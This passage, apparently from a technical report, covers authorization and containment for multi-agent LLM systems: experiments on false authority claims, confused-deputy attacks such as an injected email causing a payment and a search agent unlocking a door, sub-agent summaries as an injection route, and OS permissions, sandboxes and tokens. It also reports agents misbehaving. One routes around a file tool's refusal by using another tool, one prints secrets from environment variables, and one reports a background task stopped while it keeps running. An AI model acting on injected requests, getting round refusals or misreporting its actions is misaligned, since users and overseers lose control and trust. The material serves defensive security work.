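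The next experiment let the relays rewrite the message, using 30 tasks and 20,160 calls. In one authorization setting, switching from route A to route D reduced the rate of actions executed on false claims by 33.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 points for Claude. The rate did not change for Nemotron and rose by 6.7 points for Llama. Ten of 27 comparisons met the large-effect rule, but no effect recurred in three models. The routes differed in several ways besides length, and the relays also changed the content, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause. An operator who finds a safe arrangement with one model would need to test it again before switching to another model.

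**Cues of identity and delegation.** An earlier study of 24 tasks compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated agent with delegated authority. Only Claude and Nemotron passed the study's validity checks. On false claims, delegation raised requests for the protected action by 33.3 to 41.7 points for Claude and by 33.3 to 37.5 points for Nemotron. Requests on true claims rose by similar amounts. The gap between true and false claims never exceeded 4.2 points in either direction, so the cue made the models more willing to act but didn't help them tell true claims from false ones.

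That study combined identity with delegation. A later one varied five cues over 60 different tasks, with no tools attached and 1,800 calls. Each cell of this table gives the percentage of cases in which the model requested the protected action, first on false claims and then on true ones:

| Cue shown with the claim | Claude | Nemotron | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 56.7 | 98.3 / 95.0 |
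| Wording that asserts authority | 0 / 0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Verified identity, but no authorization | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 98.3 / 98.3 |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46.7 / 48.3 |
| Unrelated metadata in the same format | 0 / 0 | 83.3 / 83.3 | 95.0 / 98.3 |

Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, so the identity cue had little room to change either rate. Nemotron stopped acting when it was shown a verified identity, but unrelated metadata made it act more often than it did with no cue, so its response may have little to do with identity. Designers can't assume from these results that a "verified sender" line in a prompt will have a predictable effect.

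In a study of 48 tasks, each model faced 240 cases in which the claim was false and the accompanying proof failed the tool's check. Nemotron requested the protected action in 52.1% of these cases and Llama in 54.2%, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5.4 and none for Claude. The tool executed none of these requests because it is designed to reject every invalid proof. This protection would not hold if the agents could bypass the tool.

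After each of the 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model a current record of the true state, and it chose a safe step every time. A broker that returns the current facts with a refusal may therefore help agents recover, although the test does not show how they would respond to a refusal alone.

Another test used ten kinds of defective or altered proof. Only replaying an old proof greatly reduced requests in at least three models. Requests fell by 73.3 points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can notice an old date in its input, but only the tool can check whether a signature is valid.

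**Compromised signers.** The authority cut does not predict what a model will request. In a study that varied the number of compromised signers, Nemotron requested the action on 40% to 50% of false claims even when no signer was compromised and no valid proof of a false claim could exist. Claude requested nothing until the number of compromised signers reached the cut. It then requested the action on 40.0% of false claims with one required signer, 33.3% with two specified signers and 3.3% with any two of three. Under this last rule, Claude also took the protected action on only 0.8% of true claims, so the 3.3% is not good evidence that it could tell false claims from true ones.

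In a separate test with Llama, the tool committed no false claims below the cut and all of them at the cut. Llama was the only model in this test because Claude and Nemotron failed the pilot's eligibility checks, which excluded models for cautious behaviour as well as technical errors. Llama also requested the action on most unsigned claims and invalid proofs in the other experiments, so its 0% rate below the cut is not evidence of general restraint. A planned test of all three structures together produced no usable results because some relays broke the required message format.

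The synthetic tasks do not measure how often such failures occur in deployed systems, but they show that an operator needs to log requests and completed actions separately. A log of completed actions alone would have shown zero for both Claude and Llama on invalid proofs, even though Llama had tried to act in more than half the cases.

### Persuading a stronger agent

If a tool requires only that the caller hold a valid credential, a less privileged agent can cause a change by persuading a more privileged one to request it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this confused deputy problem between agents as a case in which an agent without a permission asks an agent that has it, and the privileged agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction. Language models are especially susceptible because they are generally not trained to question the authority of whoever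 sends a prompt. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same weakness in pipelines where agents accept one another's instructions and summaries without verifying the sender's authority.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces one such attack:

1. A user authorizes an orchestrator, an agent that divides a job among others, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
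2. The orchestrator reads an email that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user authorized only reading.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can authenticate its caller, but it cannot tell that the request began in an email.

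The credential proved that the finance sub-agent could make payments, but not that anyone had authorized this one. A tool that required a signed authorization tied to the specific invoice would have rejected the payment, because nobody had signed one.

Information can leak in the same way without an attacker. *MasDrift* (2026) points out that one agent can hand a goal to another without passing on the limits the user set. *EAIR* (2026) describes a test where an employee assistant can search only a public directory, while a specialist agent can read full personnel, finance or security records. A low-privilege requester asks for help with ordinary planning, not for private data. The assistant has to consult the specialist, which replies in free text. Four fields in each record contain unique marker strings, which show whether private data has come back.

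The test varies whether the requester's identity and scope are included with the question, whether the prompt describes the other agent as a trusted peer or an untrusted client, and whether the tool restricts access to individual fields. Only the field restrictions can work regardless of how the specialist's model interprets the question.

Claude Code instructs its model never to ask another session to do something that the user or the settings have blocked in its own session. The software checks only the receiving session's permissions. If that session is allowed to push to the repository, a message from a session without that permission can lead to a push without a prompt.

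### Tracking where a request came from

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the attack with a smart lock. In the scenario, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source on a system that already has an agent for the household locks. The search agent cannot unlock anything, but it has hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. When the user searches, the search agent broadcasts that request, and the lock agent opens the door. A benign search agent can do the same after it reads an attacker's web page. The attack also worked on two other agent frameworks.

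SEAgent, a defence system, records how information flows during each task in a graph whose points are users, agents, tool calls and databases. When an agent sends a message, SEAgent adds an arrow from sender to recipient, and it does the same for each tool call and result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path leading to it with a list of policies. The policies refer to labels that someone assigned in advance. For example, an agent is either "trusted" or "unfiltered", and a tool has low, moderate or high sensitivity.

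The policy against confused deputies denies any path that starts at an unfiltered agent and ends at a tool whose sensitivity is above low, whatever lies between. In the smart-lock case the path is:

search agent → lock agent → unlock door

SEAgent blocks the call because the search agent is unfiltered and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive, regardless of the lock agent's own permission to open the door or the wording of the message. This policy would not apply to a trusted search agent that had read a malicious page. A different policy, which blocks paths from unfiltered external content to sensitive actions, should catch that case if someone has labelled the search tool correctly.

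In single-agent tests on the AgentDojo and InjecAgent benchmarks, SEAgent blocked every attack. On AgentDojo, where agents encounter malicious text while doing office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. On InjecAgent, attacks succeeded against the undefended agent 7.19% to 80.00% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

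There is much less evidence on multiple agents. For confused deputies, Ji and colleagues present only the smart-lock case and no larger benchmark. Their multi-agent benchmark of travel and mortgage tasks ran without labels or policy enforcement, so it measured speed and task success but not how often the policies would block legitimate cooperation. In single-agent tests, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in which the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. With its memory component on, its correctness was 50.00% on tasks that needed two tools, compared with 74.39% for the undefended agent. Its correctness was higher than the undefended agent's on tasks that needed one tool (77.78% against 75.82%) or at least three (77.78% against 66.67%).

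Wrongful blocking could be a serious problem in the running example. The coder reads web pages, the reviewer reads the coder's proposal, and the broker then merges it. Because each such merge lies on a path from unfiltered content to a sensitive action, a strict policy would deny them all, as Biba's rule would. SEAgent can ask the user instead of denying, but it would then have to ask about almost every merge.

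The graph also appears to miss influence that passes through shared state. It connects agents to their own tool calls, but it has no arrow linking one agent's write to a file with another agent's later read of it. A malicious search agent could leave its request in a shared task list, and the path to the lock agent would then begin at the list rather than at the search agent. Whether SEAgent blocked the call would depend on how somebody had labelled the tool that reads the list. The labels are static, so the tool keeps its label even after an attacker writes to a previously trustworthy list.

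### When a summary gains trust it has not earned

Designers often use a sub-agent to keep untrusted text away from the main agent. The sub-agent reads a web page or an email and returns a few structured facts, so the main agent, which has stronger permissions, never sees the original text. But in May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warned that this arrangement can create a new route for prompt injection. If the main agent trusts the sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result because it came from inside the system, an attacker who misleads the sub-agent gains that extra trust.

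Suppose the coder in the running example uses a sub-agent to read bug reports from strangers. The sub-agent returns a severity from a fixed list, a file name and a one-sentence summary. A program can reject any severity outside the list, so that field cannot contain an instruction. The format still allows a summary such as "The operator has asked for this fix to skip review", which the coder would receive from the project's own sub-agent instead of a stranger.

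Structured fields can also contain harmful values without containing instructions. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and an isolated model handles untrusted text. In the test, a homeowner asked the system to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to the message. CaMeL followed the correct plan, reading the message and then granting access, but to the attacker. A program could check that the ID had the right format, but preventing the attack would have required comparing it with a separate record of the daughter's ID.

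Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to be wary of giving more than user-level trust to unverified text in a user's message that claims to come from the operator. It also says that an orchestrator acts as an operator or user towards its sub-agents, so they should give weight to its instructions. The orchestrator should treat what they return, including any instructions, as information rather than commands.

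A model that follows this rule is harder to attack through a sub-agent's summary. The rule does not help the finance sub-agent in the invoice example, because the harmful request came from the orchestrator, whose instructions the sub-agent is supposed to follow. The rule also describes what a model should do, so its effect depends on training.

A runtime can apply a stricter rule outside the model by giving each summary the trust level of the least trusted text the sub-agent read. Only values that a program has checked against a fixed list or an independent record would receive a higher level. Clark and Wilson required the same of any procedure that accepts outside input. The coder could then sort bug reports by severity automatically, but the runtime would still treat the one-sentence summaries as strangers' text, which cannot authorize anything.

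## What can operating-system permissions enforce?

A broker protects the task list only if the agents cannot edit the file directly. The operating system can block such edits because its kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices, checks every attempt to open a file, whichever tool or command makes it. The kernel is therefore closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a check inside a single tool is, although the Linux kernel is far too large to be analyzed completely, as he required.

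### User IDs, owners and modes

On Linux, every process (a running program) has a numeric user ID, which can represent a person or a piece of software. Suppose the operator has ID 1000, the broker 2000, the coder 2001 and the reviewer 2002. All four belong to a group called `project`, and only the broker belongs to a second group, `broker`.

Each file has an owner, a group and a mode such as 0640. The last three digits of the mode set the rights of the owner, the group's members and everyone else, in that order. Each of these digits is the sum of the rights granted: 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. Mode 0640 lets the owner read and write, lets the group read, and gives everyone else no access. On a directory, read permission allows listing the names inside, write permission allows adding, renaming or deleting entries, and execute permission allows passing through to reach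 a file.

The operator could set up the project like this:

| Path | Owner | Group | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/state/` | broker | project | 0750 |
| `/srv/state/tasks.json` | broker | project | 0640 |
| `/srv/state/broker.key` | broker | project | 0600 |
| `/srv/config/` | operator | broker | 0750 |
| `/srv/config/rights.toml` | operator | broker | 0640 |
| `/srv/coder/` | coder | project | 0750 |
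| `/srv/coder/parser.py` | coder | project | 0640 |

When a process opens a file, the kernel uses only one of the three permission digits. It uses the owner's digit if the process's user ID matches the file owner's, the group's digit if the process belongs to the file's group, and the last digit otherwise. It applies the same rule to every directory in the file's path.

| Attempt | Digit that decides | Result |
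|---|---|---|
| Coder reads the task list | Group, 4 | Allowed |
| Coder writes the task list | Group, 4 | Refused |
| Coder reads the broker's key | Group, 0 | Refused |
| Coder reads the configuration | Everyone else, 0 (on the directory) | Refused |
| Broker reads the configuration | Group, 4 | Allowed |
| Broker writes the configuration | Group, 4 | Refused |
| Reviewer reads the coder's code | Group, 4 | Allowed |
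| Reviewer writes the coder's code | Group, 4 | Refused |
| Operator writes the configuration | Owner, 6 | Allowed |

These results reproduce much of the access matrix without relying on either agent's model. Any program the coder starts also runs with ID 2001, so a script or test suite gets the same refusals as the coder.

File permissions don't restrict an agent in two cases. First, the kernel checks the mode when a process opens a file, not at each later read or write. If the operator removes a right while the coder has the file open, the coder keeps its access until it closes the file, so the operator should restart the agent after such a change. Second, a file's owner can change its mode, so an agent should not own any file that it must not change. For example, setting `parser.py` to read-only would not protect it from the coder, which could set it back.

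hyperhive uses modes to protect tokens from software builds. Builds in an agent's container run without a sandbox of their own, under separate user IDs (typically 30001 to 30010), and a build script can read any file that those users can read. hyperhive therefore requires mode 0600 or stricter for every credential file in an agent's state directory.

### Why the directory matters as much as the file

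A file's mode controls who can change its contents, but the directory's mode controls who can replace the file. Suppose the operator changes `/srv/state/` to 0770 so that the agents can leave reports there. The coder still cannot write to `tasks.json`, but it can now delete the file and create a new one with the same name. The next time the broker opens `tasks.json`, it reads a task list that the coder wrote.

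Setting the sticky bit, a Linux flag for shared directories, would change the mode to 1770. Only a file's owner, the directory's owner or root could then rename or delete the file. The coder could still create one of the broker's files before the broker does, so a separate directory for reports is safer.

Permissions on the parent directories matter too. If the coder could write to `/srv/`, it could rename `state` and put its own directory in its place, even though it cannot change anything inside the original. The broker needs write permission on `/srv/state/` because the usual way to update a file safely is to write a complete new copy and rename it over the old one, so that readers never find a half-written list.

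### Shared user IDs and root

If the coder and the reviewer both run as user 2001, the kernel gives them the same permissions on every file. Each can change the other's files, stop the other's processes and connect to the same services. Li and colleagues found that under all three coding agents they tested, a process could read the environment variables of another process of the same user, which often contain secrets such as API keys. When asked to read such a secret, the agent in Codex CLI printed it in five of five runs and the one in Claude Code in four of five. The model in Gemini CLI masked the secret each time, although its access to the secret was not restricted.

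Running each agent as a separate process isolates its memory but not, by default, its files. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a runtime in which every agent is an ordinary operating-system process instead of an object inside one large program. The kernel keeps the agents' memory separate, and an operator can stop an agent or limit its resources with standard tools. However, the agents share the filesystem by default. A child process starts with its parent's user ID, so a sub-agent has the same rights to files as the agent that created it.

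An ordinary process cannot switch to a different user ID. A runtime that a person starts from their own account therefore needs help from a more privileged program to give each agent its own ID, which may be one reason many runtimes don't.

That more privileged program usually runs as root, the account with user ID 0. Root can read and write files regardless of their modes, change their owners and start processes as any user. Linux divides these powers into separate rights called capabilities, so an operator can give a program only some of them. An agent that can run arbitrary commands as root has no meaningful file restrictions on that machine unless another mechanism confines it.

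File modes in hyperhive's containers stop build scripts from reading an agent's tokens. They do not restrict the agent, because it has root rights.

### A broker on a local socket

The coder cannot write to `tasks.json`, so it needs another way to update its tasks. The broker can provide one through a Unix domain socket, a connection point for programs on the same machine that appears as a file with an owner, a group and a mode. If the socket's owner is the broker and its group is `project`, mode 0660 lets only the four parties connect.

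A status change then works like this:

1. The coder connects to the socket, and the kernel checks that it has permission to do so.
2. The broker asks the kernel for the user ID of the process that connected, and the kernel returns 2001.
3. The coder requests "ready for review" for task 12, on condition that the task is still at version 7.
4. The broker looks up user 2001 in its rules and finds that it is the coder, that task 12 belongs to the coder and that the status is on the permitted list.
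5. The broker checks the version, writes the new status and records the change under ID 2001.

The broker gets the coder's user ID from the kernel, so the coder never has to identify itself, and the broker can ignore the words "from the operator" if they appear in a request. Lampson's message system uses the same principle.

The reported ID belongs to the process that opened the connection. If the coder's sub-agents run under ID 2001, the broker cannot distinguish them from the coder or from one another. Two containers may also each have a user 1000, and the broker receives the same ID from both unless the operator maps them to different numbers on the host. Giving each container its own socket avoids this problem. None of this works between machines, where the broker needs a key or certificate to identify the caller.

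A local socket also offers a way to avoid Hardy's confused deputy, because a Linux process can send an open file through a Unix socket. When the coder wants the broker to save a test log, the coder could open the destination file itself and pass the open file to the broker. Because the kernel checks the coder's permissions when the file is opened, the broker would write only to a file that the coder had permission to write. The open file serves as the kind of capability Hardy proposed.

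### hyperhive's root helper

If a broker ran as root, a deceptive request could make it change anything on the machine. hyperhive avoids this by splitting its central software in two. The main service, which handles messages, scheduling and approvals, runs as an ordinary user called `hive-core`. Only a small helper program, `hive-priv`, runs as root, for jobs such as starting a container.

The helper listens on a socket with mode 0660 and the group `hive-core`, so only the main service's user can connect. hyperhive's documentation does not describe a further check on the caller's user ID, and such a check would add little when only one user is permitted.

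The helper accepts only a fixed set of operations. It can create, start, stop and destroy containers, read their logs, set their processor and memory limits, and write an agent's token to a file with mode 0600. It has no operation that runs an arbitrary host command. Before acting on a container, it checks that the container's name follows the naming rule for agents or belongs to one of three known service containers.

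One operation reloads the web server, which runs on the host and so falls outside the list of containers. The helper's code therefore fixes the name of that service so that the caller cannot substitute another. hyperhive's developers generalize this into a rule that when nothing confines what a privileged operation can affect, its target must be hard-coded. As a further precaution, the host's service manager starts the helper only when a request arrives and lets it write to only a few paths.

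The helper limits the damage from a takeover of the main service, but an attacker who controlled `hive-core` could still destroy every agent's container, because each request would be a permitted operation on a permitted name. Another operation writes the list of host directories that a container can reach, so the host's protection depends partly on which lists the helper accepts.

### Checking symbolic links

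A program that opens files for others must also handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. The web dashboard in hyperhive shows logged-in users notes from agents' state directories, and the service behind it can read many agents' directories. If an agent placed a link to another agent's private file in its own directory, the service could use its own permissions to follow the link and display the file.

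The service guards against this with five checks:

1. The requested path must begin with one of two permitted directories, one for agents' notes and one for shared documents.
2. No part of the path below that directory may be a symbolic link.
3. After the service resolves any remaining shortcuts, such as `..` for the directory above, the path must still be inside a permitted directory.
4. Within an agent's files, the path must lead to the `state` subdirectory, which excludes its configuration and repositories.
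5. The file's mode must let everyone read it.

The third check would not be enough by itself, because a link from one agent's notes to another's leads to a path that is still inside the permitted directory. Only the second check catches such a link. The fifth check makes the service respect a file's mode even though the service's own account could read more.

If a program checks a path and then opens it in a separate step, an agent could replace the file with a symbolic link between the two steps. The Linux system call `openat2` can prevent this by refusing symbolic links as it opens the file.

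### Containers, virtual machines and other limits

User IDs and modes control access to named files. Other mechanisms hide files altogether, cut off the network or restrict what a process can ask of the kernel:

| Mechanism | What it adds | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Container | A separate view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel, which all containers share |
| Virtual machine | A separate kernel for each guest system | Whatever directories and network routes the operator shares with the guest |
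| System-call filter (seccomp on Linux) | Refusal of whole kinds of request to the kernel | Individual files, because the filter cannot inspect the file name in a request |
| Landlock | Limits that a process places on itself and its future children, without root rights | Processes outside the restricted group |
| Mandatory access control (SELinux or AppArmor) | Central rules that a file's owner cannot change and that can confine root | Anything the policy's author permitted by mistake |

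A virtual machine gives the strongest separation in this list, because a flaw in the guest's kernel does not by itself expose the host. However, it uses more memory and takes longer to start. Neither a virtual machine nor a container protects a directory that the operator shares with write access. If the coder's container includes the real main branch as a writable directory, the coder can change the branch without leaving the container.

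Containers also help an operator stop an agent. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code could report that it had stopped a background task while the task's process kept running. Stopping a container ends all the processes in it, whatever the runtime's task list contains. The kernel can also limit a container's memory and processor time, but it cannot count tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, so the runtime has to enforce any spending limit.

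Landlock suits sub-agents because a runtime can use it without root. Suppose the coder starts one sub-agent to write documentation and another to write tests. Both have user ID 2001, but each could limit itself to its own directory before it runs any tools. The kernel then allows an access only if both the file's mode and the Landlock rules permit it, and a process cannot remove the limits later.

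Under mandatory access control, the administrator sets rules that file owners cannot override. Christodorescu and colleagues cite SELinux as an example of a policy at the interface between processes and the kernel. Under such a policy, the administrator could forbid the reviewer from reading the coder's file, and the reviewer would still be unable to read it even if the coder made it readable to everyone.

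These layers can interfere with one another. The default AppArmor policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents bubblewrap, which Claude Code uses for its Linux sandbox, from creating an isolated environment until an administrator adds an exception. A system-call filter that blocks Unix sockets would also cut the coder off from the broker. Allowing every Unix socket could be worse, because some connect to powerful services. Anthropic warns that access to the control socket of Docker, a common container program, effectively gives access to the whole host.

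### The Claude Code sandbox

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands and the processes they start. As of October 2026, according to Anthropic's documentation, it is off by default. It uses bubblewrap on Linux and a built-in system called Seatbelt on macOS. Once a user turns it on, these are the default limits:

| Access | Default for a sandboxed command |
|---|---|
| Writing | The working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added |
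| Reading | The whole computer, except certain denied directories |
| Network | No direct route; a proxy outside the sandbox lets through connections to approved hosts |

By default, sandboxed commands can read files that hold credentials. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the AWS credentials file and the directory of SSH keys as examples. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each file or directory to block, or turn on a setting that blocks reading in the home directory and other places that hold users' files.

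The network limit makes broad read access less risky, because a command that reads a key cannot send it to an arbitrary server. But the proxy filters by host name and, by default, does not inspect encrypted traffic, so if a user approves a site where anyone can post, such as GitHub, a command could send the key there. File and network limits also depend on each other. Anthropic points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could leak SSH keys, while one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

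The sandbox also protects configuration inside directories that are otherwise writable. A command cannot change Claude Code's settings, its hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points), Git's hooks or shell startup files in the working directory. Without this rule, a command could edit a settings file to give itself more access next time. Users cannot exempt these paths individually, but they can turn off all the sandbox's file restrictions.

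Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not cover the file reading and editing tools, which follow permission rules instead, or hooks and local tool servers, which run with the user's full access. According to Anthropic, an operator who wants to enclose these as well has to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox. If the built-in sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it, so administrators who depend on it need to change that setting.

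Claude Code applies its permission rules before a command starts, based on the command's text, while the operating system's sandbox limits the process as it runs. The sandbox's limits hold even if the command does more than its name suggests, so Claude Code can run sandboxed commands without asking for approval. In the mode that asks before most actions, the boundary around the working directory is only an approval prompt. Anthropic notes that once a user approves a shell command, the command can write anywhere the user's account can.

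The sandbox doesn't separate agents in the same session. Sub-agents run in the parent's process and use the same sandbox configuration, so they can all change the same files in the working directory.

### What coding agents carry over from operating systems

To find out how much of this protection exists inside coding agents, Li and colleagues went through standard operating-system textbooks and listed 116 mechanisms in 19 areas, such as files, scheduling and identity. For each, they looked for a counterpart in agent products:

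| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Present with essentially the same behaviour | 11 |
| Present, but dependent on the model or on a check that does not cover every path | 26 |
| Present, but with different behaviour | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms are protections, and all four separate the agent from the host rather than parts of the agent from each other. Resource limits were missing, along with nine of the 12 mechanisms for files.

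Most of these verdicts are judgements about design. Li and colleagues based 84 of them on their own reading of product documentation and architecture, and "missing" means only that they found no counterpart. Another researcher might divide the mechanisms differently, so the figure of 65 is more useful as evidence of a broad pattern than as a precise measure of risk.

They then tested 25 mechanisms in thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Each run used a fresh container with no internet access. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls in place of the model, which showed whether the product itself would block an action. In others, the model gpt-6.1-sol made the decisions. The results matched the original analysis for 16 mechanisms, refined it for seven and changed the verdict for two.

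These products check access in individual tools, so a refusal by one tool did not always prevent the change. In all five runs of one test with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent made a change that its file tool was designed to refuse, and in four of them the tool had already refused it. Codex CLI's default mode did better because its kernel sandbox limits every tool that runs inside it.

The agent could have done this without hostile intent, by treating the refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task and trying another tool. If each agent had its own user ID, both of this agent's tools would run as user 2001, and the kernel would apply the same permissions to both.

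In all 45 runs, which covered three products in three permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the working directory exactly when its parent could. Separate user IDs would change this only if the runtime also started each sub-agent under a different ID or limited it in some other way.

With permission checks turned off, all three agents could write to their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in a mode that automatically accepts edits. The experiment did not test whether the products would apply the changes. The operator can prevent these writes simply by owning the settings files and giving the agent's account read-only access. The kernel then blocks the write in every mode.

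The experiments covered one model and specific versions of each product, without the interactive interface. Li and colleagues usually ran each real-model test five times, so even when all five runs agree, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate extends down to 57%. The experiments measured whether particular limits held, not how often attackers succeed.

### When the kernel permits the wrong edit

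The kernel checks which process is opening which file, but it cannot determine whether a permitted edit is the one somebody approved. The coder has permission to write to `parser.py`, so the kernel allows the edit whether it fixes a bug or adds a back door. The broker has permission to write to the main branch, so if a fault makes it merge version 5 of a proposal when the reviewer approved version 4, the kernel allows that too.

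File permissions are also too coarse for many rules. The coder may change the status of its own tasks but not their priority, and both are in `tasks.json`. The operator could put each field of each task in a separate file with its own owner and mode, but that would be awkward to manage, and the kernel would still accept any text as a status.

File modes also cannot detect lost updates. In tests by Li and colleagues, only Claude Code's own writing tool rejected an edit based on an outdated copy of a file. The agents still kept the other party's changes in all 99 valid runs with a real model, because they reread the file or appended to it. That is encouraging, but it depends on how the model edits files. If the broker makes every write, it can check the version each time.

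In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) trace this limitation to the assumption that each user or service has stable intentions. An agent's behaviour changes with its task, so they argue that its permissions should also specify which parameters it may use, for how long and for what purpose. They propose putting these checks in a layer above the kernel, but do not test this design.

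### Permissions on resources

AC4A (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) is a working prototype of such a layer. It defines a permission as a resource paired with an action. Resources form trees. For example, a calendar might divide into years, months and days, and a permission for June 2026 would cover every day in that month. The application's developer chooses the actions, typically "read", "write" and "create".

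Before each call to an application, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and subtracts the ones that the agent holds. Let *N* be the resource needed for one action, and let *h₁*, …, *hₖ* be the resources for which the agent has permission to perform that action. AC4A begins with *R₀* = {*N*} and calculates:

*Rᵢ* = the union of *diff*(*n*, *hᵢ*) over all *n* in *Rᵢ₋₁*

The function *diff*(*n*, *h*) returns the part of *n* that *h* does not cover. AC4A allows the call if nothing remains at the end, and repeats the calculation for every action the call requires.

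Suppose an agent wants to read a calendar from 20 June to 10 July and has permission to read June and 1 to 5 July. Subtracting June leaves 1 to 10 July, and subtracting the second permission leaves 6 to 10 July. AC4A refuses the call and shows the user which dates lack permission. The subtraction function may leave in dates that a permission covers, which causes an unnecessary refusal, but it must never remove a date that the permission does not cover.

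In one demonstration of AC4A, the user let an agent read the calendar for June 2026. AC4A blocked the agent's attempts to read July and to create an event on 29 June. Later the agent had permission to search for flights but could not book one until the user approved that specific flight. AC4A then blocked its attempt to read a credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a web browser, because AC4A covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent could see them.

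In the running example, the broker could apply this method to the task list. The coder would have "write" permission for `Task(12)::Status` but not for `Task(12)::Priority`, so the broker would refuse a request to change the task's priority, even though both values are in one file. Because the permission is attached to the resource instead of a particular tool, the same rule would apply to every operation the broker offers. The kernel's file permissions would still have to stop the coder from editing `tasks.json` directly.

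AC4A depends on an accurate description of what each call does. If the developer's code reports that a call reads only January when it reads until mid-February, AC4A checks permission only for January. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the system's main practical limitation, especially for websites whose layout changes. On web pages, the agent can still see any element that nobody has described. Sharma and Grossman also triggered the forbidden requests by hand in their demonstrations, so they did not measure how AC4A performs in long tasks or against a determined attacker.

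Naming a more specific resource can make a permission work more like an approval. The operator could include the version in the resource and let the broker merge only `Proposal(31)::Version(4)`. The permission would then not cover changes the coder adds after the review. But AC4A's permissions last until someone removes them, so if the operator later reverted the merge, the broker would still have permission to merge the same version again. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, but AC4A does not yet have them.

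## How are keys issued to agents, and where are they kept?

When the coder pushes its branch to a code host on another machine, that host cannot get the coder's user ID from the kernel, so the coder has to present a credential. How long the credential lasts and where it is stored between uses largely determine what a thief could do with it.

### The life of a key

Suppose the coder is working on task 12 and needs to push code to one branch of a remote repository. A token issuer, which could be part of the broker, manages the key in five stages:

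1. It verifies which workload is asking. A workload is a running piece of software, such as the coder's process.
2. It mints a token that states the coder's rights, and signs it so that the code host can detect any alteration.
3. It delivers the token to the coder's process and to no other.
4. It renews the token shortly before expiry if the coder still has the task.
5. It revokes the token if the task ends early or something goes wrong.

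The token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What the code host does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The project's token service | Finds the public key that verifies the signature |
| Owner | Coder agent, session 31 | Records the name in its log |
| Audience | The code host | Rejects tokens meant for other services |
| Scope | Push to branch `task-12` | Refuses every other operation |
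| Expiry | 10:15, 15 minutes after issue | Refuses later requests |
| Identifier | Token 8841 | Looks for it on a list of revoked tokens |

The code host can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the host will then accept a revoked token until it expires. To cut off access sooner, the host has to consult an up-to-date list of revoked tokens or check each request with the issuer.

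Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine. According to Anthropic, the virtual machine receives a separate token with reduced rights for each session, and revoking it does not affect the user's own credentials. An administrator can therefore stop the agent without locking out the user.

A token should not outlive the agent that uses it. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US standards agency NIST, notes that organizations often run short-lived agents without realizing that the agents' credentials need to be short-lived too. A key issued to a sub-agent that runs for four minutes may keep working for months.

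### The first proof of identity

To get a token in the first stage, the coder must prove its identity. Using a password for this is a problem because somebody has to give the coder the password, which then stays in its environment as a long-lived secret.

Attestation avoids this by relying on facts about a process that the process does not supply itself. The best-known system of this kind for server software is SPIFFE, a standard for naming workloads and proving their names, together with SPIRE, a program that implements it. A SPIFFE name has a trust domain and a path, such as `project-runtime` and `/agent/coder`. SPIRE consists of a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a local service on each machine. (SPIRE's own term for the local service is "agent", but it contains no model.)

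In the running example, SPIRE would work like this:

1. The operator registers a rule with the server: on this machine, a process with user ID 2001 is `/agent/coder`.
2. The local service starts and proves which machine it is on. On a cloud machine it can present a document that the cloud provider has signed. Other machines can use a security chip.
3. The server checks this evidence and gives the local service an identity of its own.
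4. The coder's process connects to the local service through a Unix socket. It presents no password or key.
5. The local service gets the caller's user ID from the kernel, as the broker does. It can also look up the program's path, its hash (a fingerprint of the file) or its container.
6. If these facts match the operator's rule, the coder receives a certificate, which links its name to a public key, and the matching private key.
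7. The local service replaces the certificate before it expires, by default after an hour at most.

The coder can then show this certificate to the token issuer and receive the token for its branch, so nobody has to put a secret in its configuration.

The proof is only as reliable as the evidence it starts from. If neither a cloud provider nor a security chip can confirm the machine's identity, the operator can give the local service a single-use code, but this code is itself a short-lived secret. Any process on the machine can read some cloud documents. SPIRE accepts such a document only once for each machine, so the operator should start the local service before any agent.

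Like the broker's socket, attestation cannot distinguish agents that run the same program under one user ID, or sub-agents inside their parent's process. A coding agent that has read an attacker's comment also passes every check, because its identity has not changed.

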